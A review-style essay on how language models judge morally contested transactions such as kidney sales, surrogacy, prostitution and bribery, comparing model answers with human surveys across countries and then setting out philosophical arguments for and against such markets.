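People often disagree about hard moral choices, and some would rather not choose. *Who Gets the Kidney?* tested whether eight models share this hesitation. In each question, two patients who differ in age, drinking habits or number of dependents need the same kidney. About 17 percent of human answers went against the majority's choice. The models went against their own usual answers only 0.2 to 6.3 percent of the time, depending on the model.

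The researchers then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it in most scenarios, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, but still much less than people did. Indecision remained uncommon among the models when the researchers replaced the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "I need more information" or two other alternatives.

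Training on human decisions only partly solved the problem. After the researchers fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 human answers, the models did flip coins, but more than 60 percent of their flips came in cases where the human respondent had made a choice. When the respondent had flipped a coin, the models made a choice more than 75 percent of the time. Some of this mismatch is unavoidable, since two people can answer the same question differently.

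Flipping a coin is a reasonable way to choose between two patients, but not to decide whether a sale should be legal. Someone undecided about a sale would instead give an answer such as "uncertain", which covered the middle of the ethical scale in Roth and Wang's survey.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), by three of the four researchers who ran the kidney study, later found almost the opposite. It tested 12 mostly newer models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. Two patients needed a kidney, and they differed only in that Patient B had smoked, drunk heavily or abused drugs. Earlier research had found that 67.6 percent of people would give the kidney to Patient A and 3.2 percent to Patient B. The models chose to decide at random in 82.6 percent of trials.

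The models still preferred chance when the researchers reworded the option as "flip a coin" or "leave it to chance". Hosseini and colleagues think the results differ from the earlier study's because of the scenario. The patients in the new study had the same prognosis and differed only in a habit that the models did not count against them.

But the models' choice of a lottery reflected a firm view rather than indecision. Their average agreement that it would be unfair to decide by the patient's habit was 5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for people. Most models also chose the lottery in nearly every run.

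The models were also more lenient than people. They held patients just as responsible for their unhealthy behaviour, with an average rating of 4.43 out of 5 compared with 4.42 for people, but were much less willing to say that it was Patient B's own fault if the kidney went to someone else. So a model that judges an act harshly may not want to punish the person who did it. It might similarly disapprove of selling a kidney but oppose any penalty for the seller.

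Other models have been uncertain when the question was hard. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave 28 models 680 deliberately ambiguous dilemmas, such as whether to tell a white lie. They asked each question repeatedly in six forms and measured how evenly each model's answers split between the two options. Most models had no clear preference, but several commercial models did, and those models tended to agree with each other. The survey didn't collect human answers to the ambiguous dilemmas, so it can't show how much uncertainty would have been right.

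### A preference for "no"

Some apparent condemnation may come from a habit of answering "no". *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four models with 285 Americans. The questions included 13 moral dilemmas, one of which was whether to allow medically assisted suicide (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). The models were more likely than people to recommend doing nothing (omission bias), whether or not acting would break a moral rule. Unlike people, they also tended to answer "no" even when the researchers reworded a question so that "no" meant the opposite.

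Both biases persisted in a second experiment with new wordings and in a third with everyday dilemmas from an online forum. A fourth experiment compared versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had strong biases, but the pretrained version did not, and neither did a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Chatbot training seems to have produced the biases, at least in this model family.

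A model with these biases could seem harsh or permissive about the same transaction, depending on how the question is worded. "No" sounds like condemnation if a researcher asks whether the law should allow kidney sales, but like tolerance if she asks whether the law should ban them. Omission bias would also lead the model to favour existing law, so it would oppose legalising surrogacy in Germany and oppose banning it in California. Roth and Wang asked people whether each exchange should be legal. If researchers gave a model only that wording, a bias toward "no" would make it look harsher than it is.

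Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, built a larger test that separates a preference for inaction from a view about the outcome. In one pair of questions, a friend could put down a badly injured deer. In the first version, the question is whether you will have the friend do it. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether you will stop him. Answering "no" to both means the deer lives in the first version and dies in the second, so the answers can't reflect a consistent view about whether the deer should live.

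Across 218 such pairs, the share of double "no" answers ranged from 6 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55 percent for Gemma 3 12B. Gemini made the opposite mistake, answering "yes" to both questions, in 23 percent of pairs. Lee and colleagues had selected these scenarios as likely to expose omission bias. Across the eight models, the average rate of double "no" answers was about 30 percent on these scenarios and 17 percent on a random sample of all valid scenarios. Lee and colleagues did not test people, so their results show that the bias exists but not that it is stronger than in humans.

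The same method would work for transactions. In one version, a regulator could decide whether to approve a surrogacy clinic, and in the other, whether to block an approval that will otherwise go through. A model that really opposes commercial surrogacy should refuse the approval in the first version and block it in the second.

### Question format and model age

Question format explains only some of these results. Marraffini and colleagues found that the wording of the answer scale changed the models' ratings, so they averaged the ratings across six versions, some with the scale reversed. Most models still rejected harm for the greater good more strongly than people did. Vitali and Banaji presented the man and the woman in both orders, and Claude gave Person X the lowest possible fairness rating every time, so the order can't explain that rating.

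Evidence from forced choices is weaker. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) found that models mostly shared people's preferences about whom a self-driving car should spare, but applied them more uncompromisingly. Oh and Demberg later showed that relabeling the options could change these choices. A forced choice can also make a slight preference look like a strong one. A model that finds paid surrogacy barely acceptable may call it "acceptable" every time, just as an enthusiastic supporter would.

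Model age doesn't consistently predict how strongly a model condemns, either. In *Outraged AI*, the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were closer to people than the other two models in how emotion and cost affected their decisions, but they were not necessarily more lenient. DeepSeek-R1's odds of punishing were about 45 times the human odds, compared with 35 times for the older GPT-3.5. Larger models had lower rates of omission bias in all three model families for which Lee and colleagues tested two sizes. In Llama 3.1, the rate fell from 49 percent at 8 billion parameters to 11 percent at 70 billion.

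In the newer kidney study, extended reasoning brought most models' judgments of responsibility closer to people's but, if anything, made them more likely to choose a lottery. It is hard to tell how much of the change since the 2025 study comes from newer models, because the scenario also changed and only Llama 3.3 70B was tested in both. Testing the newer models on the 2025 scenarios would separate the effect of the models from that of the scenario. The ratings of Person X also need repeating, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o are now well behind the leading models.

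## Do models flatten differences between societies?

In Roth and Wang's survey, paid surrogacy received an average ethical rating of 45 out of 100 in Germany and 62 in the United States. A model that predicts 52 for Germany and 55 for the United States flattens the difference between the countries, while one that predicts 20 and 90 overstates it, perhaps because its training text contains a stereotype of strict Germans and permissive Americans. A model could also get both averages right and still flatten opinion within each country, for example by giving every simulated German a rating close to 45.

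In the best recent test, leading models made societies look about half as different as they are, but the test covered everyday manners, not transactions. The evidence on transactions comes from a few survey questions, 33 statements about surrogacy, and three stories about bribes.

### The two standard surveys

Researchers usually compare models with the World Values Survey or with a 2013 survey by the Pew Research Center. The seventh wave of the World Values Survey (2017 to 2022) asked people in 55 countries how justifiable they found 19 kinds of behaviour, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Pew asked people in 39 countries whether each of eight behaviours was morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. Researchers then convert both sets of answers to a scale from −1 to 1 and average them by country.

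Very few of these 27 items are transactions. Only prostitution, in the World Values Survey, clearly fits the definition of a repugnant transaction. The survey also includes accepting a bribe in the course of one's duties. Both parties to a bribe may be willing, but the official cheats the public, so bribery is closer to ordinary harm. Pew asks about gambling, in which willing people exchange bets. It also asks about drinking alcohol and using contraceptives, which people have to buy, but the questions are about using them, not selling them.

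Most of the other items, such as divorce, abortion, homosexuality and the death penalty, involve no exchange. They can test whether a model can identify which countries are strict about sex and family life, but not whether it can identify where people object to payment. Neither survey covers kidney sales, surrogacy, interest or price gouging. On the prostitution item, respondents rate whether it is justifiable, not whether it should be legal.

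### What a high correlation can hide

This line of research largely starts with Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*. They tested GPT-3, three sizes of the older GPT-2, and Sentence-BERT, a model that represents sentences as numbers. For the GPT models, they compared pairs of sentences such as "In [country] prostitution is always justifiable" and "In [country] prostitution is never justifiable". They used five pairs of endings and calculated:

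moral score = average over the five pairs of log(probability of the approving ending ÷ probability of the condemning ending)

A positive score means the model is more likely to continue the sentence with approval. Ramezani and Xu then calculated a single correlation between these scores and the human averages, across all pairs of country and topic. For GPT-3, the correlation was 0.41 on the World Values Survey and 0.50 on Pew. When it answered multiple-choice questions instead, the figures were 0.35 and 0.66. For the largest GPT-2 model, they were 0.21 and 0.47.

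These figures are weaker evidence about national differences than they seem. GPT-3's correlation with the World Values Survey was 0.35 when the researchers left the country out of the sentences, and naming the country raised it by only 0.06. Most of the match came from general patterns in which behaviours people condemn. On the Pew survey, naming the country raised the correlation more, from 0.34 to 0.50.

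A model can flatten all the differences between countries and still correlate strongly with human ratings. Suppose people in three countries rate theft at −1, −0.9 and −0.8, and prostitution at −0.5, −0.3 and −0.1. A model that rates theft at −0.9 and prostitution at −0.3 in every country would still have a correlation of 0.92 with these six ratings, because it rates theft as worse than prostitution, as people in all three countries do.

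A group at Utrecht University published two follow-up studies in 2025. One of them, *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025), extended the method to 20 models. It added a second sentence, "People in [country] believe [topic] is [judgment]", and asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for a number from −1 to 1. The correlation with World Values Survey responses was 0.54 for GPT-3.5 and 0.50 for GPT-4o. Several open models had correlations near zero or negative, including Llama 2 70B at −0.33. On a scale two points wide, the average error across models was 0.49 for gambling and 0.80 for bribery, with prostitution in between. The study did not report how far apart the models placed the countries, so it cannot show whether the models understated national differences.

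Later in 2025, some of the same researchers obtained much higher correlations with a different prompt, which tells the model to recall a country's norms on a topic, reason step by step and then give a score (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025, *EvalMORAAL*). On the World Values Survey, the correlation was 0.90 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.89 for GPT-4o. The table shows the average errors for the three items closest to transactions. The top group is Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini Pro.

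| Item | Top models | Middle group | Lower group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostitution | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Accepting bribes | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Gambling | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.31 |

For prostitution, the top models' error is equivalent to about 1.4 points on the survey's original ten-point scale. The table doesn't show whether the models were too harsh everywhere, too lenient everywhere or wrong about which countries are strict, and each would need a different correction.

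The human averages are also flawed. According to their method descriptions, both follow-up studies replace "don't know" and missing answers with 0 before averaging, on a scale that starts at 1. If a tenth of a country's respondents decline to answer about prostitution and the rest average 3, the country's average drops to 2.7, making it look stricter than it is. *EvalMORAAL* instead places missing answers at the midpoint of the scale, and acknowledges that this pulls the averages toward neutral.

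### How much the differences shrink

The second follow-up, *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025), measured flattening directly by calculating how much the scores for each topic varied between countries. The average variance was 0.075 in the World Values Survey, but only 0.004 to 0.021 in the five models reported. In the Pew survey, it was 0.138 for people and 0.006 to 0.032 for the models. The models also did not reliably identify the topics on which countries differ most. When the researchers asked whether two countries' judgments on a topic were similar, the models did no better than chance.

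That last result is the most convincing, because the comparison of variances is flawed. The models' scores were differences in log probability, which are not in the same units as survey ratings, so a model's scores could reflect every national difference and still vary little. The models were also small, with fewer than a billion parameters, and some were already several years old.

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) avoided both problems by having recent models predict answers on the survey's own scale. More than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate it was to do 15 everyday things, such as talking, flirting or reading a newspaper, in each of 10 situations. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated each society's average rating for each of the 150 scenarios.

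For each scenario, the researchers divided the standard deviation of a model's estimates across societies by the standard deviation of the survey averages. A ratio below 1 means that the model's estimates vary less across societies than the survey averages do. The average ratios ranged from 0.43 for GPT-5.4 to 0.49 for GPT-5. Some of the variation in any survey is sampling noise, but correcting for it raised the ratios only slightly, to between 0.47 and 0.54.

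The models were also poor at identifying which societies were strict. The researchers calculated the correlation across societies separately for each scenario, so a model got no credit for knowing that some behaviours are ruder than others. The average correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.33, far below the 0.90 in *EvalMORAAL*. The surveys differ, but much of the gap probably comes from how the two studies calculated their correlations.

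Within a single society, the models spread their ratings of different scenarios more widely than people did, so a tendency to avoid extreme ratings doesn't explain the flattening between societies. A model can exaggerate the difference between two acts and still understate how much countries disagree about either one.

The models did best on behaviour that people often called vulgar, especially kissing and flirting. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences in such behaviour. If so, models may be more accurate about national views on prostitution than about national views on interest or price gouging, but nobody has tested this.

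Models also tend to do worse outside the West. In *EvalMORAAL*, the average correlation was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the others. Thin training data could explain this gap, but so could differences between the societies themselves. Eriksson and colleagues also found that models made smaller errors for more developed societies, but those societies tended to have less unusual norms and ratings that varied more from one scenario to another. Accounting for these two features removed most of the advantage, and sometimes all of it.

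### Thirty-three statements about surrogacy

*CIVICS* (Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues, 2024), an earlier data set, includes surrogacy, a contested transaction that the large surveys omit. It contains 699 statements on immigration, disability rights, LGBTQI rights, social welfare and surrogacy. Native or near-native speakers chose them from official documents, news agencies and campaign groups in five languages. Only 33 concern surrogacy: 13 from Canada, seven each from the United Kingdom and Singapore, and six from Italy.

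Five open models, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, were asked whether each statement was true and why. They received non-English statements both in the original language and in English translation. Another model classified 351 of the responses as refusals. Of these, 240 were responses to English translations of German, Turkish, Italian and French statements, so the models were more likely to refuse a statement in translation than in the original. Alibaba's Qwen alone produced 257 of the refusals. Its most common explanation was that it lacked access to real-time information, which has little to do with moral sensitivity.

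Only three of the 351 refusals concerned surrogacy. The five models gave about 195 answers on the subject, so they refused roughly 1.5 percent of the time, compared with 5.6 percent for the whole data set. This suggests that they did not treat surrogacy as a forbidden subject, but it does not show whether they judged it as Canadians or Italians do, because Pistilli and colleagues did not collect ratings from the public.

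A data set of 33 statements is too small for comparing countries. Only six are Italian, so a single unusual one can noticeably change the result. The Italian statements also make different claims from the Canadian ones, so a model that agrees more often with the Canadian set may be responding to milder claims. At least one statement, that a surrogate is the child's legal parent at birth, describes United Kingdom law rather than making a moral claim. Cohere's Command-R rated it true, while Mistral rated it "not universally true" because other jurisdictions have different rules, so their answers differed over which country the question concerned.

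### Bribes in nine languages

*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (Powdthavee, 2026) tests a possible reason why models judge payments differently across languages. In a country with honest police and working courts, paying a bribe is clearly wrong. Where officials routinely demand bribes, paying may be the only way to get a permit, and people may write about it more forgivingly. A model might learn this attitude from text in a country's language and judge a bribe more leniently in Hindi than in Danish.

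Powdthavee chose nine languages: Danish, Japanese, English, Chinese, Swahili, Hindi, Thai, Indonesian and Bengali. He matched each with scores for corruption, the rule of law and press freedom where people speak it. Scores on the corruption index, where higher means less perceived corruption, ranged from 89 for Danish to 23 for Bengali. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, read short stories and rated how acceptable the conduct in them was on a scale from 1 to 5.

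Three of the stories are about bribery. A driver who is certain he did nothing wrong pays a police officer, an importer pays a customs official to release goods, and a would-be shopkeeper pays for a faster permit. Other stories cover protest, whistleblowing, favouritism and tax evasion. Control stories cover private matters that don't involve institutions, such as feigning illness to skip a friend's party. For each story, Powdthavee averaged the ratings in each language and calculated the standard deviation of the nine averages.

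In the first study, the stories about institutions described the problem openly. The results supported none of the five predictions. Ratings differed between languages no more for these stories, about bribes and taxes, than for the controls, about private lies (the average standard deviations were 0.19 and 0.20). Language accounted for less than 0.2 percent of the variation in ratings.

The second study added ambiguous versions of the stories. In the explicit version of the first bribery story, the driver knows that contesting such charges is expensive and rarely works. In the ambiguous version, some people who contest them succeed and others fail, and it is unclear whether the driver would succeed. The table shows how much the nine languages differed on each bribery story.

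| Bribery story | Standard deviation, ambiguous version | Standard deviation, explicit version |
|---|---|---|
| Police officer | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Customs official | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Business permit | 0.25 | 0.22 |

The models' answers differed more between languages on the ambiguous version of all three. On those versions, the answers were generally less accepting of bribery in Danish and Japanese than in Hindi and Bengali. This pattern only partly follows the corruption scores, because Bengali has the lowest score but the answers were most lenient in Hindi.

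Across all 15 pairs of stories, however, the planned comparison between ambiguous and explicit versions was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). Ratings differed more between languages for the ambiguous stories than for the controls (p = 0.007), but not reliably more for the explicit stories (p = 0.14). Powdthavee also checked whether ratings differed more between languages associated with more different institutions. For the ambiguous stories, the correlation was 0.16, which could easily be due to chance. It rose to 0.52 when he removed Chinese, but he decided to do this after seeing the data and says the result needs a new test.

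He calls his explanation "alignment suppression". On this account, models learn different attitudes from different languages, but post-training makes them respond uniformly to obvious cues such as corruption. An ambiguous story contains fewer of these cues, so the different attitudes show in the models' answers. He explains the Chinese exception by citing earlier research in which models' answers in Mandarin leaned toward Western values. He also suspects political moderation in DeepSeek, which, in Mandarin, judged the stories about institutions more harshly than Western models did but showed no reliable difference on the controls.

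A simpler explanation for the main pattern is that the explicit story describes an appeal as likely to fail, so a model doesn't need to assume anything about the local police. The ambiguous story leaves this open, so a model may assume whatever is typical in text in that language. In both versions, a police officer offers to settle the matter for a payment, so a model with a trained response to bribery should recognise the bribe in either. Testing the same models before and after post-training would help decide between the explanations, but Powdthavee tested only finished models.

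The study has no human ratings of the stories, so it can't show whether the differences between languages are too small, too large or about right. GPT-4o also produced the versions in other languages, and some of the differences may come from its wording. The stories are about people who pay bribes under pressure, while the World Values Survey question is about officials who accept them, and someone can excuse a driver who pays but still condemn the officer who takes the money.

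### When a difference is a stereotype

A model that shows larger differences between countries isn't necessarily more accurate. Ramezani and Xu compared their models' scores with the survey separately for rich Western countries and for all others. In four of six tests, the models rated accepting a bribe as more acceptable in the other countries than people there did. (There were five models, and GPT-3 was tested in two ways.) The researchers worry that English text tends to associate conduct such as political violence with non-English-speaking cultures, and that this association could show up in a model's scores as approval. The same could happen with bribery, although people who have to pay bribes may hate them more than anyone.

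In three of the six tests, the models also overstated how acceptable prostitution was outside the rich West. This error is harder to classify, but it would flatten a real difference if Western countries are more accepting of prostitution, as they tend to be of other sexual behaviour. The same models could therefore flatten national views on prostitution and stereotype national views on bribery, and an average over all topics would hide both errors.

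These models date from 2022 or earlier, and no newer study appears to have tested stereotypes about transactions specifically. Powdthavee cites research from 2024 and 2026 on moral values more generally, in which models overestimated the moral concern of Western populations and underestimated that of others. A model with this bias might predict that people in poorer countries have few objections to kidney sales because its training data includes reports of illegal sales there.

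### Disagreement within a country

Most of these studies compare a model with national averages, so they can't detect flattening within a country. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found this kind of flattening in answers to value surveys. When models played people from a particular country, their answers varied much less than those of real respondents. Their average answer also moved only part of the way toward the country's real position.

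Asking a model the same question many times doesn't solve the problem. Its answers vary because the model generates words partly at random, whereas people in a country disagree partly because they differ in religion, age and politics. Roth and Wang, for example, found less support for legal surrogacy among people who regularly attended religious services. A model that represents a country well should reproduce that gap between religious and secular citizens. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* uses the European Social Survey, which suits this kind of test because it records respondents' demographic characteristics along with their values, though it covers values and opinions in general.

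### Naming a country, changing the language, describing a person

Naming the society in a prompt is not enough to prevent flattening, since Eriksson and colleagues did so in every prompt of their main test and still found it. When no society was named, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the fourth model's ratings were second closest to its estimates for the United States. But these ratings were not especially close to what Americans had said in the survey. A user who asks about surrogacy without mentioning a country may therefore get an answer that reflects an inaccurate picture of American opinion.

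How the prompt uses the country also affects how closely a model's answers match those of people there. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) gave four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey in 13 combinations of language and country. They compared four methods: asking in the local language only, mentioning the user's country, telling the model to answer as a person from that country, and asking it to predict how such a person would answer. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far each answer was from the spread of real answers. The table shows how much closer each method brought the model to the real answers, compared with its default answer in English. A negative number means the model moved further away.

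| Model | Local language only | User's country | Role-play | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing the language alone hardly helped and made three of the four models slightly worse. Prediction worked best for every model except Claude, which did about equally well with all three methods that mentioned a country. But even GPT-5.4 improved only modestly, with its distance from real opinion falling from 0.343 to 0.270. Its answers moved by 0.261 on average, so much of the movement brought them no closer to real opinion. The gains were largest on subjects such as religion and gender roles.

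Part of the remaining distance is unavoidable, because each model gave one answer per question. If a country divides evenly between the two ends of a scale, any single answer is on average 0.5 away from people's actual answers. To see whether the models knew how divided a country was, Wedgwood and colleagues would have had to ask them what percentage of people choose each option, which is also a more useful question for a contested transaction.

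Local languages helped more in the study of everyday norms, where the prompt also named the society. For a subset of 16 societies and 30 scenarios, using the survey's own language removed between 22 and 69 percent of the flattening, depending on the model. But in a smaller test that combined four societies with four languages, the extra variation matched real differences better in only two of the four models. A prompt's language also doesn't identify the country when many countries share that language. Algeria and Saudi Arabia used the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the models reproduced the difference between them in either English or Arabic.

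Describing a person in more detail might restore some of the variation within a country, but it can also introduce stereotypes. Wedgwood and colleagues cite earlier work in which prompts about nationality produced stereotyped justifications. The study of calibrated value personas proposes basing simulated people on the variation in real survey answers, so that the model doesn't have to infer a person's values from their nationality. For kidney sales, this would require surveys that record what different people in a country think of such sales, or at least values that predict those opinions.

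Training on survey answers is a more direct remedy. Ramezani and Xu trained GPT-2 on individual responses to the World Values Survey, and its correlation with the national averages rose from 0.27 to 0.83 on combinations of country and topic that it had not seen. The correlation was 0.76 for countries missing from the training data, but only 0.51 for missing topics. The training also weakened the model's match with the moral ratings of a group of English speakers, from 0.80 to about 0.70. The result for missing topics is the most relevant to kidney sales and surrogacy, because the World Values Survey asks about neither.

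## When a transaction is contested rather than harmful

People everywhere condemn contract killing, so a model can condemn it equally for every country without obscuring any disagreement. But a model that gives the same answer about paid surrogacy for California and Spain may obscure a real one. In their 2026 chapter on the morality of market exchanges, Elias and colleagues similarly distinguish unambiguously unethical market behaviour from voluntary exchanges that could benefit both sides but remain contested because of what is being sold or its price.

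Opponents of contested markets mainly argue that the sale exploits the seller, corrupts the thing sold, or gives the rich unfair access to it. Each argument has a serious reply, which is more convincing for some transactions than for others.

### Exploitation

The philosopher Debra Satz calls a market "noxious" when the circumstances around it spoil an otherwise ordinary exchange. Satz (2023), in *Democracy & “Noxious” Markets*, describes two such circumstances. One is weak agency, as when a party lacks important information or the deal affects people who had no part in it. The other is a large difference in power, for which her examples include kidney sales, price gouging in disaster areas and the international trade in toxic waste. Applied to kidneys, the argument has three steps:

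1. Many people who would sell a kidney are poor or badly informed, and cannot bargain with the buyer as equals.
2. A buyer who gets a kidney on terms that only such a person would accept takes wrongful advantage of her, even if the money leaves her better off.
3. The law should stop people from taking advantage of one another in this way.

Critics mostly attack the third step, arguing that if selling a kidney is a poor woman's best option, a ban takes it away and leaves her just as poor. Satz accepts much of this. She writes that banning a noxious market often only drives it underground, as the thriving black market in kidneys shows, and that governments should look for ways to deal with the weakness itself. For kidneys, this could mean a high fixed price, independent medical advice and a waiting period before surgery.

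The reply is less convincing if a legal market changes what happens to poor people who don't want to sell. If moneylenders began to treat a spare kidney as collateral, a borrower who wanted to keep both kidneys would get worse terms. Every seller might gain from selling while the poor as a group lost. Satz uses health insurance to show how closing off an option can help everyone. When healthy people are free to go without insurance, the remaining customers are sicker, so prices rise and still more people drop out. Whether kidney sales would leave the poor as a group worse off depends on how the market works. Lenders would find it harder to treat kidneys as collateral in a market with a single public buyer than in one with private brokers.

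### Corruption

Suppose a government managed to ensure that every kidney seller was comfortable, well informed and well paid. Many prominent opponents of markets in the body would still want to restrict them, as the legal scholar Krawiec (2023), in *No Money Allowed*, points out. They believe that the sale itself expresses and encourages the wrong attitude to the body. The political philosopher Michael Sandel is the best-known defender of this view, which runs roughly as follows:

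1. Some things deserve a particular kind of regard, such as love, reverence or respect.
2. Buying and selling them encourages people to value them in a lower way, as commodities.
3. That attitude spreads to people who never take part in the trade.
4. The state therefore has a reason to restrict the trade even when it wrongs neither party.

In the case of kidneys, the fear is that people will come to see one another as collections of spare parts.

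The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson made a related case against paid surrogacy in her 1990 article *Is Women's Labor a Commodity?* She raises two objections that a higher fee would not resolve. She argues that a surrogacy contract treats parental rights as something to sell, when parents should hold them in trust for the child, and that it requires the surrogate to suppress any love she develops for the child during pregnancy.

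A lecture published by Fondation Latsis (2023) contrasts friendship, which nobody can really buy because money destroys it, with a kidney, which works just as well after a sale. The speaker concludes that an objection to kidney sales needs an independent moral argument. He then asked for a show of hands, and only nine or ten people in the room favoured a free market in kidneys.

The second and third steps of the corruption argument are factual claims, and the evidence for them is mixed. The British social researcher Richard Titmuss argued that paying for blood would weaken altruism and the bonds of community. Krawiec cites a later field experiment in which rewards for donors reduced neither the supply nor the quality of donated blood. But in a famous study of Israeli day-care centres, more parents collected their children late after the centres introduced a fine for lateness. The fine may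 have replaced a sense of obligation with a price. Because the fine was small, parents may instead have inferred from it that lateness was less of a nuisance than they had thought. The *Taboo Trades* podcast episode "Markets Without Limits with Jason Brennan & Peter Jaworski" discusses whether money corrupts people's motives or changes what they learn about a situation.

Defenders of markets also point out that people who trade with each other often come to trust each other, as *Can Trust, Reciprocity, and Friendships Survive Contact with the Market?* argues. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks commerce always corrupts, but it is less relevant to someone who objects only to sales of the body.

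In their 2015 article *Markets without Symbolic Limits*, Brennan and Jaworski argue that the meaning of a payment is a social convention, and that people should change a convention if keeping it does serious damage. The history of life insurance suggests that such meanings can change.

This reply works better against Sandel's objection about spare parts than against Anderson, who objects to what the contract requires of the surrogate as well as to what it symbolises. Swedish surgeons pioneered uterus transplants, but, according to the review reposted by Roth, Swedish law does not let a woman use her own uterus to carry a child for someone else. An objection like Anderson's might explain this difference, if the worry is about separating a woman from a child she has borne.

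People who accept all the facts can still disagree about the first step of the corruption argument, because they differ on what kind of regard a kidney or a pregnancy deserves. The argument can therefore give someone a good reason to oppose a sale without showing that the sale harms anyone.

### Unfair access

A market gives things to those who can pay for them, but many people think medical need should decide who gets a kidney when a patient's life depends on one. This objection to a kidney market is much weaker if a public agency pays the donors and allocates the organs by need.

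Unequal access is usually a reason to subsidise something rather than to ban it. Few people would forbid the sale of houses because the rich buy better ones. A ban can even make access less equal. Germany bans surrogacy, for example, but wealthy German couples can still pay for it in California.

The objection is stronger when one person's purchase leaves less for everyone else. Satz argues, for example, that parents who can pay to leave the common school system tend to leave with others of the same class and race, so children lose the chance to grow up with classmates unlike themselves. Whether the objection applies to kidney sales depends on who the sellers are. If people who would have donated to a stranger sell to a rich patient instead, a poor patient waits longer, but if payment attracts people who would never have donated, he waits no longer than before, and possibly less.

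### What may be given may be sold

According to Taboo Trades, Brennan and Jaworski's central claim is that if you may do something for free but don't have to, there is some way you may do it for money. They reject the idea that some things are fine to give away but wrong to sell.

They use the claim to put the burden of proof on their critics. Most people admire someone who gives a kidney to a stranger. If selling the kidney is wrong, the payment must be what makes it wrong, and the critic has to explain why. She may answer that the buyer exploited the seller or jumped the queue. But these problems depend on who pays, how much, and who gets the organ, so a different arrangement could avoid them.

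The claim is narrower than the slogan "markets without limits" suggests. It allows extensive regulation, and it is about what is morally permissible, which may not translate into a workable law. It also covers only what is up to the seller, so it doesn't permit a judge to sell verdicts, because she has no right to choose whichever verdict she likes.

Vote selling is a harder case for the claim. A citizen may vote for a candidate as a favour to a friend, which suggests that she may also do it for money in some way. Brennan has defended some vote sales, but many readers will see this implication as a reason to reject the principle. Satz would say that the vote isn't wholly the citizen's own, since it is part of a system for making decisions together. The disagreement is then about what counts as "up to you", which the principle alone cannot settle.

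The words "some way" also make it less useful in practice. Even if an innocent form of kidney sale exists, a broker recruiting in a poor village may be offering something different.

### The costs of a ban

Roth's argument is about what happens after a government bans something. *Sex, drugs & surrogacy*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), reports his comparison of drug dealing with murder for hire, both of which American law punishes severely. Hired killers commit almost none of the roughly 20,000 murders a year, but more than 100,000 people a year die of opioid overdoses, and over 40 percent of federal prisoners are serving time for drug offences. Roth's explanation is that nobody wants to be murdered, while drug users want drugs and will look for ways to get them.

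Bans reduce trade, as The Economist's *What heroin, horsemeat, sex work and surrogacy reveal about modern morality* notes in its review of his book. But the remaining trade moves underground or abroad, where nobody enforces safeguards. Rhode Island provides some evidence that legalisation can reduce harm. State lawmakers accidentally legalised indoor prostitution, and the economists Scott Cunningham and Manisha Shah found that sexual assaults and sexually transmitted infections fell as a result.

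Roth also wants both sides to admit the harms of their positions. *Moral Economics in Japanese; with commentary by Fuhito Kojima* (Roth, 2026) reposts an account of this proposal, which draws on an idea of Frank McCormick's. Opponents of paying kidney donors should begin by accepting that their position leads to tens of thousands of deaths a year, and say that the arguments against payment are important enough to justify those deaths. Roth, who now thinks it is time to consider payment seriously, admits in turn that donating might turn out to be a bad decision for some donors.

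The opponent's declaration assumes that payment would save those patients. Someone who doubts that payment would raise supply that much, or who expects unpaid donors to withdraw, could reasonably refuse to make the declaration.

Others complain that Roth avoids the moral question. The Economist's reviewer thinks *Moral Economics* too often treats other people's principles as an irrational bias to manage rather than as positions to argue against. A blog post, *Roth and Satz on repugnant/noxious markets* (2012), made a similar complaint about his earlier work, arguing that unless Roth says which values matter, he cannot say whether a market, a lottery or rationing is the best way to allocate something. Satz's own review of the book is forthcoming in the *Journal of Economic Literature*.

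The complaint is partly fair. We can't determine how much weight to give dignity by counting deaths, and bribery remains unacceptable even though bans all over the world have failed to end it. But anyone who wants a ban to protect poor sellers should care whether it protects them, and Roth's evidence is directly relevant to that question.

### Whether repugnance is evidence of wrong

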